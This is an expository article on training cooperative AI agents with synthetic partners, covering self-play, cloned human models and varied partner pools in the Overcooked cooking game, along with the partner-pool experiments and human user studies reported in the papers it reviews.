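# What synthetic partner populations miss about real humans in cooperative AI training

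## How artificial partners are used to train cooperative AI

In cooperative AI training, researchers build software agents that pursue a shared goal with a partner, usually in the hope that the partner will one day be a person. The agent might control one of two cooks in a video game kitchen, play a team card game, drive among other cars or help someone with office work. Researchers mostly train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the outcome, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that earned more. Researchers call a complete rule for choosing actions a policy.

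Training a cooperative AI takes far more practice than people can supply. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran 4,096 copies of a cooking game in parallel on one graphics processor, at about 30,000 frames a second. That is about 150 games a second at the 200-step length their human participants played. Researchers therefore train the AI with a synthetic partner, meaning any artificial stand-in for a person, and often test it with one too.

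### Why a partner's mistakes matter

Self-play, the best-known form of training with artificial partners, has an agent play with copies of itself. It produced superhuman programs for chess and Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small game trees to explain why that success might not carry over to teamwork. In both trees, the agent moves left or right, then the human moves left or right, and each ending has a payoff.

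In the competitive tree, the human wants the agent's payoff to be low, so the agent plans for the worst case and goes right, where it can expect 3. The human then blunders, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, both players receive the same payoff. The agent goes left because it can get the highest payoff there, 8, if the human makes the matching move. The human blunders again, and both players get 1, the lowest payoff.

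In general, wrongly assuming that a human plays perfectly is safe when the human is an opponent but harmful when the human is a partner. Let $r(a,b)$ be the agent's payoff when it plays $a$ and the human replies $b$. A competitive agent that assumes a perfect opponent picks the $a$ with the highest $\min_b r(a,b)$, so it gets at least the payoff it planned for, whatever the human does. A cooperative agent that assumes a perfect partner picks the $a$ with the highest $\max_b r(a,b)$, so it can get at most the payoff it planned for.

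Competent partners can also fail to coordinate because they follow different conventions. A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if both partners follow it. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers and score 1 point only if they pick the same one. Two copies of an agent can settle on the fourth lever and score 1 every time, but a second run of the same program may settle on the seventh. If one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1, two strangers can score 0.9 by both recognizing that it is the only lever they can tell apart from the rest. Choosing at random among the other nine would give them an average of only 0.11. Self-play never finds this solution, because an agent training with a copy of itself can score 1 by settling on one of the other nine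 levers. The paper's method shuffles the partner's labels during training so that arbitrary agreements no longer work.

Cross-play, which tests an agent with agents from separate training runs, quickly exposes this kind of failure. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that avoid collisions by swerving. Whether a pair learns to swerve left or right in self-play is random, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

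Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner without practicing together first, but authors disagree about who counts as a partner. For Hu and colleagues, the partner is also an agent built for this setting. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) also use the term narrowly, for partners trained by the same algorithm, and use "ad-hoc teamplay" when the partner may come from anywhere. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) use the two terms interchangeably and apply them to human partners. Because humans aren't trained by an algorithm, success in the narrow sense is weak evidence that an agent will coordinate well with them.

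### Where the partners come from

Self-play needs no human data, and the partner improves at the same pace as the agent. For more variety, researchers build a pool of partners. Strouse and colleagues trained 32 agents separately by self-play and kept three versions of each: the untrained network, one saved at half its final reward, and the finished agent. Separate runs produce different conventions, and the early versions stand in for weaker players. A new agent then trains with partners from this pool. Zhang and colleagues still used the same two stages in 2026, but also varied the kitchens.

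Behavioural cloning fits a model to recordings of people so that it predicts the action a person took in each situation. Carroll and colleagues split their recordings of human pairs in two and fitted a model to each half. They used one model as a training partner and the other as a human proxy, which replaces people when an agent is tested. Clones are unreliable in situations the recordings do not cover. Some of the clones in this study repeated one action endlessly, such as walking into each other, until the researchers added a rule that forced a random move after three steps in the same spot.

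Human-regularised training combines cloning with reinforcement learning. The agent earns reward as usual but is penalised for departing from a model of human behaviour. Dizdarević and colleagues built human proxies this way for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to driving agents.

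Some artificial partners follow hand-written rules. Cornelisse and colleagues tested their driving agent among cars that follow a lane and adjust their speed to keep a safe gap from the car in front. Other partners have human limits built in. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), for example, gives its simulated players delays and coarse perception.

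The newest kind of artificial partner is a language model with written instructions. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) gave GPT-5-mini a manual for the cooking game and an agreeable, extraverted or neurotic personality, then had it choose one of six moves at every step. These partners were used only for testing. *CollabBench* (2026) uses language-model partners for both testing and training. DeepSeek-V3.1 plays teammates from written profiles while a smaller model learns to work with them. When the AI under test is an assistant or a dialogue system, the program that plays its user is called a user simulator.

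### What the training objective rewards

For a pool of $m$ partners $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m$, let $J(\pi,\pi_i)$ be the average total reward when policy $\pi$ plays with partner $\pi_i$. Training looks for

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}J(\pi,\pi_i).$$

The solution is a best response to the pool, the policy that scores highest on average with its members. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compares this average with the one designers care about, the expected score with real people, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_H\sim P_H}[J(\pi,\pi_H)]$, where $P_H$ is the unknown distribution of real people's policies and the pool is a guess at it.

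An agent trained with artificial partners can fail when a person's preferences differ from theirs. In one example, players in a kitchen can make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are far away. Every partner in the training pool learned to use onions. When the trained agent is paired with a person who prefers tomatoes, it keeps adding onions, and the resulting mixed soups are worth nothing.

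Training did nothing to prevent this because the objective only averages the agent's scores with partners in the pool. Suppose two policies, A and B, act identically as long as the partner cooks onions, but when the partner brings a tomato, A helps and B ruins the soup. No partner in the pool ever brings a tomato, so $J(A,\pi_i)=J(B,\pi_i)$ for every $i$. The two averages are therefore equal, and the objective does not favor A. The agent may still behave sensibly, because neural networks often carry over habits from similar situations, but the objective does not select for this.

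Training can give too little weight to some behaviour even when the pool contains it. In a hypothetical pool of ten partners, one policy might score 10 with nine partners and 0 with the tenth, while another scores 8.5 with all ten. Training for the average score favours the first policy, 9 to 8.5, although it fails completely with one partner. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021) point to this weakness in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* and sample difficult partners more often. This pushes training towards maximising the lowest score, but only among partners in the pool.

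Variety alone does not make a pool of synthetic partners good enough for training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) notes that a pool of agents acting at random is very diverse but, unless it is enormous, unlikely to prepare an agent for humans. No single partner has to be realistic, however. Carroll and colleagues suggest that inaccurate human models would suffice if together they covered the range of human behaviour, and Zhao and colleagues prove a version of this. If some member of the pool is close enough to a given person's policy, the agent's score with that member sets a lower bound on its score with the person. This is the best theoretical argument that synthetic partners can suffice, but nobody can check whether the pool contains such a member without data on the person. Sheng and Paleja also hold that no simulation can cover human behaviour exhaustively.

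A pool can also lack partners with the ability, which many people have, to switch to a better convention when led to it. In the usual pool, each partner sticks to one convention, so the trained agent learns to follow. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) observe in *ConventionPlay* that such an agent defers even to a poor convention, because it has never met a partner it could lead to a better one.

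### Five human traits

Adaptation here means changing behaviour in response to a particular partner, and it includes willingness to switch. Carroll and colleagues saw human players adapt to agents that kept to one delivery route even when a person stood in the way. The players worked out what these agents were doing and moved. Learning means getting better at the task itself with practice, whoever the partner is.

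Communication covers what people convey beyond the literal message, including by the choice and timing of their actions. It depends on partners interpreting these signals the same way. Self-trained Hanabi agents have used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card is playable. Carroll and colleagues remark that no human would immediately understand this.

Fatigue is a decline in performance the longer someone works on a task, which rest can reverse. *Intraindividual Variability in Inhibitory Function in Adults with ADHD*, a psychological study of reaction times, defines inconsistency as variation within the same person that development, learning and fatigue do not explain.

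One round is not enough to distinguish these. In the invented scores below, four people each start at 60. They rest after round 4 and switch to a different AI partner in round 7.

| Player | Rounds 1–4 | Rounds 5–6, after a rest | Rounds 7–8, new partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who learns | 60, 67, 73, 78 | 80, 82 | 82, 84 |
| Experienced player who adapts | 60, 67, 73, 78 | 79, 80 | 61, 68 |
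| Tired player | 60, 56, 51, 47 | 78, 74 | 70, 66 |
| Erratic player | 60, 81, 57, 78 | 62, 80 | 59, 77 |

The tired player's performance declines, then recovers after the rest. The erratic player's performance varies throughout, with no trend. The novice and the adapting player look identical for four rounds, and only the change of partner distinguishes them, because the novice's skill at the task carries over to the new partner but the adapting player's habits were fitted to the old one and do not. A real experiment would have to vary the order of the partners across participants, in case the second partner is worse.

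Real people can also improve with practice and tire at the same time. *Differential effects of prolonged work on performance measures in self-paced speed tests* points out that in sufficiently complex tasks practice can offset or even outweigh the effect of fatigue, so steady scores may hide both. Measuring performance over shorter intervals can help separate the two effects. *Daytime Sleep Enhances Consolidation of the Spatial but Not Motoric Representation of Motor Sequence Memory* reports that participants in a finger-movement experiment improved from one block of trials to the next while slowing down within each block. After a two-hour break, the slowing was no longer detectable, and the improvement across blocks continued.

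### Fixed parameters and fixed behaviour

Most synthetic partners are frozen, meaning their parameters (the numbers that make up the network) do not change while the agent trains. A frozen partner can still react to the other player. Dizdarević and colleagues stress that "fixed neural parameters do not imply static behaviour". Their Hanabi proxies take the whole history of the game as input, so an unexpected move by the other player changes what they do afterwards.

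Fixed partners differ in how much they react to others. In a driving simulator, a car that replays a recorded human trajectory does not react at all, and will drive into the back of a car that stops in front of it. A rule-based car follows a fixed rule but brakes. A frozen network with memory can also respond to its partner's style of play during a game. The agent being trained can have memory too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* gives its agents memory so that they can work out within a game which type of partner they have. Memory does not guarantee that they will, and *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) warns that a single best response to a whole pool of partners tends to become a static generalist.

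A frozen partner's memory is usually cleared after each game, so it starts the tenth game exactly as it started the first, whereas a person starts the tenth with nine games of experience with this particular agent. Using saved versions of a partner from different stages of training gives the agent both weak and strong partners, but never a weak partner who gets stronger as they play together.

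## Self-play agents meet real players in Overcooked

Overcooked is a video game in which players control chefs who cook and serve dishes together. In 2019 Carroll and colleagues built a simplified two-player version because existing test environments had not been designed to make coordination difficult. They used it to test whether agents that had only played with agents like themselves could work with a person. Researchers still use their recordings of human play, from which Zhang and colleagues built human proxies in 2026.

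### The game and its five kitchens

The simplified game contains only onions, dishes and soups. Players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns both players 20 points. At every step, a player moves in one of four directions, does nothing, or interacts with whatever is in front of them, for example by taking an onion from a dispenser. Players cannot send messages, so they can reveal their plans only by how they move. Test games with the agents lasted 400 steps.

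The five kitchens make coordination difficult in different ways. The last two columns of the table describe the recordings of human pairs that the researchers used to build their human model.

| Kitchen | Main difficulty | Human games kept | Approximate minimum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Players easily collide in the small space | 16 | 220 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each player is better placed for a different part of the job | 17 | 280 |
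| Coordination Ring | Both players travel round a single loop of free squares | 16 | 150 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither player can serve a soup alone | 12 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter beats carrying them round, but this is not obvious | 15 | 180 |

Carroll and colleagues give an example of how coordination breaks down. One soup is ready, and a second pot still needs an onion. The human is better placed to add the onion and the agent to deliver the soup, but the human seems to be going for a dish. An agent that expects perfect play assumes the human will turn round and keeps walking towards its own dish dispenser, so both players are now fetching a dish for the same soup.

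### From recorded games to a human model

The researchers recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded pairs playing for about 1,200 steps. They discarded games that ended early or scored less than roughly what one person could earn alone (fewer than 11 soups in Cramped Room). This left 12 to 17 games per kitchen.

This filter removed the pairs who coordinated worst. If two people earned less than one could have alone, either one of them was hardly playing or they were getting in each other's way. Some were probably beginners who would have improved. An agent released to the public would play with all of these people, but the model reflects little of how they play. The cut-off is also hard to interpret in Forced Coordination, where one person alone cannot serve anything.

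The training clone and the human proxy each learn from a random half of these games, which is only about six games each in Forced Coordination. Zhang and colleagues later split the recordings 70 to 30, which left three games for their proxy in that kitchen.

Using a separate clone for testing guards against an agent that has only memorised the quirks of its training partner. But it is a weak test of how the agent will do with people, because the training clone and the test clone share a method, a source of players and a filter. Every recording also shows people playing with other people, so neither clone learned from any example of how a person responds to an AI. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the training clone is probably closer to the test clone than to a real human.

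Each clone is a small neural network whose input is 64 hand-chosen numbers describing the current situation, such as the player's location and the distance to the partner, the nearest onion and each pot. The input doesn't include earlier moves or the time. So in the same situation, the clone has the same probability of choosing each action at step 390 as at step 10. The people in the recordings may well have learned, tired or got used to their partners, but the clone cannot reproduce these changes.

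Fitting one model to many people also loses their individual styles. Suppose half the recorded players always carry onions clockwise and the other half always carry them anticlockwise. A clone fitted to all of them will go each way about half the time, and may change direction from one trip to the next. An agent that trains with this clone gains nothing from learning to identify its partner's style, because the clone has no consistent one.

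The rule that forces a random move after three steps in the same place keeps the clones from getting stuck, but it also changes how they get out of each other's way. When two people block each other, one may step back because the other is carrying a soup, whereas a clone steps back only by chance. The rule could also cut short deliberate pauses. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) reports that people do nothing in about 55% of steps and attributes this to the speed of the game. Carroll and colleagues saw no significant side effects from their rule.

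The researchers trained five versions of each clone and picked a pair in which the proxy scored slightly higher than the training clone, since they expected a real person to outplay an imitation. Paired with copies of themselves, most clones scored about as well as an average person in the first three kitchens, but the clones scored much lower in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that Overcooked clones trained on a small human dataset stay in one spot most of the time. People often wait, so some standing still is realistic, but a partner that hardly moves gives an agent little practice at avoiding collisions.

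### Scores with the human proxy

Carroll and colleagues trained two kinds of agent without human data. One learned by self-play. The other came from a population of three agents that trained with one another, while the program repeatedly replaced the weakest with an altered copy of the best. The researchers compared both kinds with a clone-trained agent, which learned a best response to the training clone through reinforcement learning.

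In four of the five kitchens, the clone-trained agent trained first with itself, then gradually switched to the clone. Agents that trained with a competent clone from the start often let it earn the points and never learned to play well, since the clone keeps working however little its partner does. A person left with all the work might slow down or quit, but the study did not examine this.

The self-play and population agents scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the human proxy. Paired with it, they struggled even to match the score the training clone got in their place. The agent trained with the clone did better than both the self-play and population agents.

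A weak partner lowers any team's score, so the researchers also trained an agent directly with the proxy to see how high a team with that partner could score. The self-play agents fell well short of this benchmark, so the proxy's mistakes don't fully explain their low scores. The clone-trained agent came closer, and the researchers attributed the remaining gap to differences between the two clones.

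They also tested planning programs, which compute their moves by searching ahead, in the two kitchens where the computation was feasible. One program planned for both players and revised the plan after every step. It did badly with the proxy, largely because its plans assumed a faster partner. A planner given an exact model of the proxy did much better. The training clone had been a good enough human model for reinforcement learning, but when the planner used it to predict the proxy's moves, the planner often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. Nothing could break the loop because the researchers had removed all randomness from the players' choices to make planning feasible.

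### Scores with sixty people

The researchers recruited 60 people aged 20 to 59 for the user study, again through Mechanical Turk. Each person played with only one type of agent, and everyone played the five kitchens in the same order. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both the self-play and population agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. In some cases, a person paired with the clone-trained agent also significantly outscored pairs of people. A frozen, memoryless partner built from a few recorded games was therefore enough to train a useful teammate, at least for one short game per kitchen.

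An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them, gave $F(2,224)=6.49$ for the type of agent. With three groups, the probability of a value at least this large by chance is

$$p=\left(1+\frac{2F}{d}\right)^{-d/2},$$

where $d$ is the second number in the brackets, here 224. This gives about .002. In pairwise comparisons, the clone-trained agent beat the self-play agent at $p=.01$ and the population agent at $p<.01$.

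These figures probably overstate the certainty. The study had 60 people, so the 224 must come from counting games. Games played by the same person are not independent evidence, but the analysis adjusted for the kitchen and the player's position and not for who was playing.

The result also depends on which games are included. After inspecting the recordings by hand, the researchers removed games in which the person did nothing or the recording was too short, along with many in which the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. They report removing 15 games with the population agent, 11 with the self-play agent and 15 with the clone-trained agent. They explain the obstructive games by saying that people knew they were playing with an AI and wanted to see where it would break.

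When the uncooperative games are included, the result weakens to $F(2,250)=4.10$. The paper reports $p<.01$, but that F value and its degrees of freedom give $p\approx.018$. The lead over the population agent remains significant, while the lead over the self-play agent narrowly misses the usual threshold ($p=.06$). Excluding these games makes sense for measuring how well an agent helps someone who wants to cook. But real people also poke at an AI to see what it does, and clones trained on games between people have no examples of this to copy.

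One of the paper's reviewers (NeurIPS, 2019) pointed out that the error bars overlapped in all but two kitchens. Another suspected that the fixed order of kitchens hid learning effects. Everyone followed the same order, so it does not favour any type of agent, but it does complicate comparisons between kitchens. People had already played four games when they reached the last kitchen, so a difference between the first and last kitchens could come from the layout or from experience.

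Several of the same researchers later tested agents with real players again in preliminary experiments for *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*. People differed so much that the experiments needed huge samples to be informative. The 2019 study, with about 20 people per type of agent, could detect a broad advantage but could not precisely measure its size in each kitchen.

### Why the advantage was smaller with people

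The clone-trained agent's advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues guess that people learned the self-play agents' habits and adapted to them, which the proxy could not do. Adapting would have helped the clone-trained agent less because it had fewer odd habits. They base this guess on watching games, and they call their account of those games speculation too.

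In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot. People used both, so an agent could wait for the person to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. The clone-trained agent had learned to use either pot.

In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually relied on both players moving around the ring in the same direction during each part of the task. People had no fixed direction and often collided with them repeatedly until the person gave way. The clone-trained agent was more flexible. It tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions, but when carrying a plate it kept to the shorter path to the pot even if someone was in the way.

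In Cramped Room, some agents stuck to one delivery route. When carrying a soup, they always went right and then down, even when going down first would have avoided a person in the top right corner. People learned to keep that corner clear.

The blocked corner is the only case that clearly shows people adapting. The single pot case shows a mismatch, but no sign that anyone adjusted. A person who gives way after several collisions may have learned the agent's habit or may have run out of patience. Scores from different parts of a game would help distinguish these explanations, since teams with a self-play agent should improve as the person gets to know it. However, the study reports only the average score per game.

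The gap could also have narrowed without any adaptation. The clone-trained agent had trained with a partner very similar to the proxy, so its score may have dropped when it met real people. The simulations and the user study also used slightly different agents. After the user study, the researchers improved their training settings and updated the simulation results, but they did not repeat the study with people.

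The recordings from the user study do show that the clone was a better guide to people than the self-play agents were. The researchers measured how well each network predicted the players' moves, using the average loss

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $p(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability the network gave to the action $a_t$ that the person actually took in situation $s_t$. A low loss means good prediction. Both clones predicted people fairly well, and the self-play and population agents did badly. To avoid numerical errors, the researchers treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. That mostly helped the self-play and population agents, which were often confident and wrong, so the true difference is even larger.

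However, a clone that predicts well may still be an unrealistic partner. Yang and colleagues fitted two kinds of clone to games played by a simulated human, one starting from random settings and the other from a self-play agent's settings. Their losses were almost identical, but the clones that started from random settings never delivered a soup. They got a low loss largely by predicting "do nothing" too often.

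If people do adapt, the agent's best choice is sometimes to keep to one strategy and let the person learn it. A clone-trained agent cannot discover this in training because the clone never adapts. Carroll and colleagues point out this limitation, and later work on adaptive partners examines it.

### A human-like partner or just a noisy one

Carroll and colleagues also offer an alternative explanation for their main result. The clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent trained with it encounters a wider range of situations. The agent may be more robust because of this variety, not because the clone resembles a person.

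They think this unlikely for two reasons. Population training is supposed to make agents more robust, but the population agent failed in the same way as the self-play agent. Planners can compute a move in any situation, familiar or not, yet the planner that expected perfect play also did badly. The first reason is weak, because three agents with the same network design that train together may not expose each other to much variety. The planner is better evidence, because a lack of practice in unusual situations can't explain its poor play. But the planner results come from only two kitchens and from games with the proxy. They show that a correct model of the proxy helps, but they don't show how much a rough model of people would help.

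A more direct test would be to train an agent with a partner that is as noisy as the clone but not fitted to human data. The paper includes no such comparison, although in a published review, a NeurIPS reviewer thanks the researchers for an apparently similar experiment with a "noisy optimality condition".

Carroll and colleagues concede that training in enough different situations might recover most of the lost performance. They suggest training one agent to work in any kitchen, which might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. Yang and colleagues later trained such agents on randomly generated kitchens and tested them with a simulated human. Agents trained with the better clones beat self-play agents in almost all the test kitchens, though sometimes only slightly. Agents trained with the clones that never delivered a soup did worse than self-play agents.

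They conclude that self-play works well in Overcooked when no good enough human model is available, perhaps because people differ from self-play agents mainly in speed. Their test favored self-play in this respect, because the simulated human in the main experiments always planned its next task sensibly and differed from a competent planner mostly in how often it paused. It had none of the preferences or misunderstandings that might cause an agent to play badly with a person, although two noisier versions gave similar results in preliminary experiments.

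Later work has tested the rival explanation more directly, and some failures do look like trouble with unfamiliar situations. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that when someone playing Cramped Room with the 2019 agents, including those trained with human data, leaves plates on several counters, the agents often stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion, even though they could still make more soup.

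## Varied pools of self-play partners in Overcooked

The clone-trained agent may have done well in 2019 because its noisy partner exposed it to many situations. If so, a varied enough set of artificial partners should work at least as well, without any recordings of people. Strouse and colleagues tested this in 2021 with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. When paired with real people, their agent scored higher than one trained with a clone, and people preferred it as a partner. This was the strongest early evidence that cooperative AI can be trained without human data.

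### How Fictitious Co-Play works

The partner pool is the one described earlier, with 32 separate self-play agents, each in an untrained, a half-trained and a finished version. The agents differ only in their networks' random starting values, but that can be enough to make one walk clockwise round a ring-shaped kitchen and another anticlockwise. Saving the early versions takes no extra training, so 32 training runs produce 96 partners.

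The new agent plays each game with a partner drawn at random from the 96. The partners no longer learn, so the agent has to adapt to them, and it has a memory to help it adjust during a game. Strouse and colleagues expect this training to prepare the agent to follow a person's lead.

### What the early copies contribute

The researchers also trained agents with altered pools. Some pools left out the untrained and half-trained copies. Some included partners whose networks differed in layer size and in whether they had memory. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per 540-step game with each of three kinds of test partner.

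| Training pool | Human proxy | Varied self-play agents | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and finished copies | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Finished copies only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Early and finished copies, varied designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Finished copies only, varied designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Dropping the early copies cut deliveries with the human proxy from 10.6 to 4.7. It also shrank the pool from 96 partners to 32, but size does not explain the drop, because a pool of only 12 partners, built from four agents each saved at the same three stages, still led to 8.4 deliveries. Varying the network designs recovered some of the loss but did not help when the early copies were present.

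The gap was widest with untrained networks. An agent trained only with experts seems to rely on its partner to do a share of the work and keep out of the way. An untrained partner does neither, so an agent trained with one has to learn to walk around it and, where the kitchen allows, to cook alone. Those skills would also help with a human proxy that often stands still. If this explanation is right, the early copies mainly taught the agent to work beside a poor partner rather than to cooperate with a good one.

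### The study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people through Prolific, an online service for research studies. Each person played 20 one-minute games with varying agents and kitchens, and after every two games rated their preference between the last two partners. Everyone played with agents from every training method, and the analysis allowed for differences between individuals. Both improved on the 2019 study, in which each person played with only one type of agent.

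Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups on average than teams with the self-play, population or clone-trained agents ($p<.001$ in each comparison). In each kitchen, they did at least as well as the other teams. Leaving out the early copies hurt performance with people, as it had in the earlier tests with artificial partners.

People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others, although its lead over the clone-trained agent was narrow ($p=.047$). They clearly preferred the clone-trained agent to the population agent ($p=.003$) even though teams with either agent delivered similar numbers of soups, so people care about something in a partner that the score does not measure.

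Judging from the recordings, people may have liked partners that stayed out of their way. The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved in 35% of steps, more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, and the researchers take this as a sign of fewer collisions. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the participant moved.

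The Fictitious Co-Play agent also split its use of the pots about as evenly as people did. In kitchens with two pots, the researchers measured the difference between the two pots' shares of use, where 0 means equal use and 1 means the player used only one pot. The agent averaged 0.11, or roughly a 55% to 45% split, and people averaged 0.14. All the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

Partners changed too often for anyone to get used to a particular agent, and the sessions, at about half an hour, were too short to show much about fatigue. The study shows that training with a varied pool can produce an agent that is a good partner at a first meeting.

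### The weak rival

The clone-trained agent in this comparison relied on very little human data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games in each kitchen, compared with the 12 to 17 that Carroll and colleagues kept. Strouse's team then split its recordings in half, so that agent's training partner and the human proxy each learned from the equivalent of two and a half games per kitchen.

Strouse and colleagues describe their clones as comparable to the earlier ones, but their clone-trained agent strongly favoured one pot in Asymmetric Advantages, whereas the 2019 clone-trained agent had learned to use either. This difference gives some reason to doubt that the clones were comparable. Perhaps a clone fitted to so few games reproduced too little of the variety in human play.

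The comparison also changes both the type and the number of training partners, because the rival trained with a single human-like partner and the Fictitious Co-Play agent trained with 96 artificial ones. A fairer test of whether human data matter would compare a pool of clones with an equally large pool of self-play agents. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining human-like play with variety, and later researchers have used generative models to produce many different partners from recordings of human play.

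*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) also supports the case for varied pools. It describes another method that trains without human data, and reports that its agent outscored a clone-trained one in most kitchens when each played with a population-trained agent. The lead was large in Asymmetric Advantages (5.27 to 2.58) and negligible in Counter Circuit (1.19 to 1.17). Because the test partner was artificial, the result is weak evidence of how well the agent would play with people.

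Comparisons between methods also depend on how carefully researchers tune each one. Yu and colleagues retrained Fictitious Co-Play with a smaller pool of 36 partners and tested it with the 2019 human proxies. In one position in Asymmetric Advantages, it scored 283, twice the best published result for any method (141). Careful tuning can double a score, so a method may lose a comparison because researchers put less effort into tuning it.

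### Half-trained agents and human beginners

Researchers still use partly trained copies of agents as stand-ins for less skilled players. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) and *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) both use 16 self-play partners and include such copies to vary their skill. Both also test their agents with a second pool built the same way. This test cannot show whether the copies resemble people, although *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery* also includes games with human participants.

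Biswas, Guan and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Pitfalls of Learning to Cooperate with Self Play Agents*, examined whether a pool that includes partly trained self-play agents represents the range of human skill in Overcooked. They conclude that it does not, because they found that self-play agents follow different learning patterns from people and that a partly trained agent behaves very differently from a low-skilled person.

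There is good reason to expect a difference, because someone who has read the instructions knows from the start that soup has to reach the serving counter, even if they press the wrong key or take a slow route. An untrained network has no such goal. "Half the final reward" is also a loose description of skill, because an agent that delivers five soups instead of ten may do everything slowly or work perfectly until it gets stuck halfway through the game.

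The finding that early copies improve training still holds, because the agents that trained with them did better with real people. But Strouse and colleagues report their results by agent and kitchen, not by participants' skill, so the results don't show whether the early copies help beginners in particular, as a stand-in for low skill should.

### Partners with other preferences

Every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play pool learns from the game score, so even the weak ones are early versions of agents trained to maximise it. Strouse and colleagues warn that their method may produce poor partners for people who approach a task differently from what its score rewards. Yu and colleagues designed Hidden-Utility Self-Play to address this problem, which they illustrate with a tomato-loving player.

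Each new partner gets a hidden reward of its own,

$$R_w(s,a_1,a_2)=\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(s,a_1,a_2),$$

where $\phi_k$ records whether event $k$ happened when the players took actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in situation $s$, and $w_k$ is the value the partner places on that event. The program draws the weights at random from a short list. In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, putting an onion in a pot could be worth −10, 0 or 10, and so could putting in a tomato. A partner with −10 for onions and 10 for tomatoes has reason to make the long walk. Some partners even lose reward for delivering a soup.

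Each partner trains alongside a second agent whose reward is the ordinary game score. The program produces 36 partners this way and keeps the 18 whose games differ most in how often each event occurs. It adds 18 conventional partners, made from six score-maximising agents, each saved at three stages of training. The final agent then trains with these two groups of 18 and learns to maximise the game score, whatever its partner was trained to maximise.

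Yu and colleagues prove that for any policy there is some hidden reward under which the policy forms part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither player can improve on by changing alone. They limit this claim to human policies that are "non-adaptive and consistent". In their proof, a partner's choice depends only on the current situation. Such a partner can step aside when the agent comes close, but it cannot remember that the agent has ruined two tomato soups and switch to onions, or get better with practice.

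The proof is also weaker than it sounds. If the hidden reward is zero for everything, the partner can't improve its reward, so any policy satisfies the condition. The pool's actual coverage depends on the events the researchers choose and the weights the program happens to draw. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing suitable events takes knowledge of the task.

The added preferences greatly improved results with a scripted partner that always tried to put tomatoes in the pot. The new agent scored 278, while Fictitious Co-Play and two other pool methods scored between 16 and 23. With the 2019 human proxies, which were trained only on kitchens without tomatoes, the new agent's advantage was small or absent. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to the proxies. When they compared how players divided the work, games between proxies covered only part of the range seen in games between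 people. A test with these proxies can therefore miss an improvement that matters to people.

They then recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens. Over 90% had never played Overcooked. The volunteers first played freely with four agents and ranked them, then played 24 games, trying to score as high as possible. The AI waited seven steps before each move because people in earlier trials disliked it when their partner moved so fast that they could contribute little.

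People clearly preferred the Hidden-Utility agent after playing freely. When they played for points, it led in Counter Circuit and in a kitchen with several kinds of order, where it scored 383 against 324 for the next best agent. In Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, all four agents did about equally well. Yu and colleagues caution that people who want a high score may adapt to the AI, so agents with equal scores could still differ in how much they adapt to the person.

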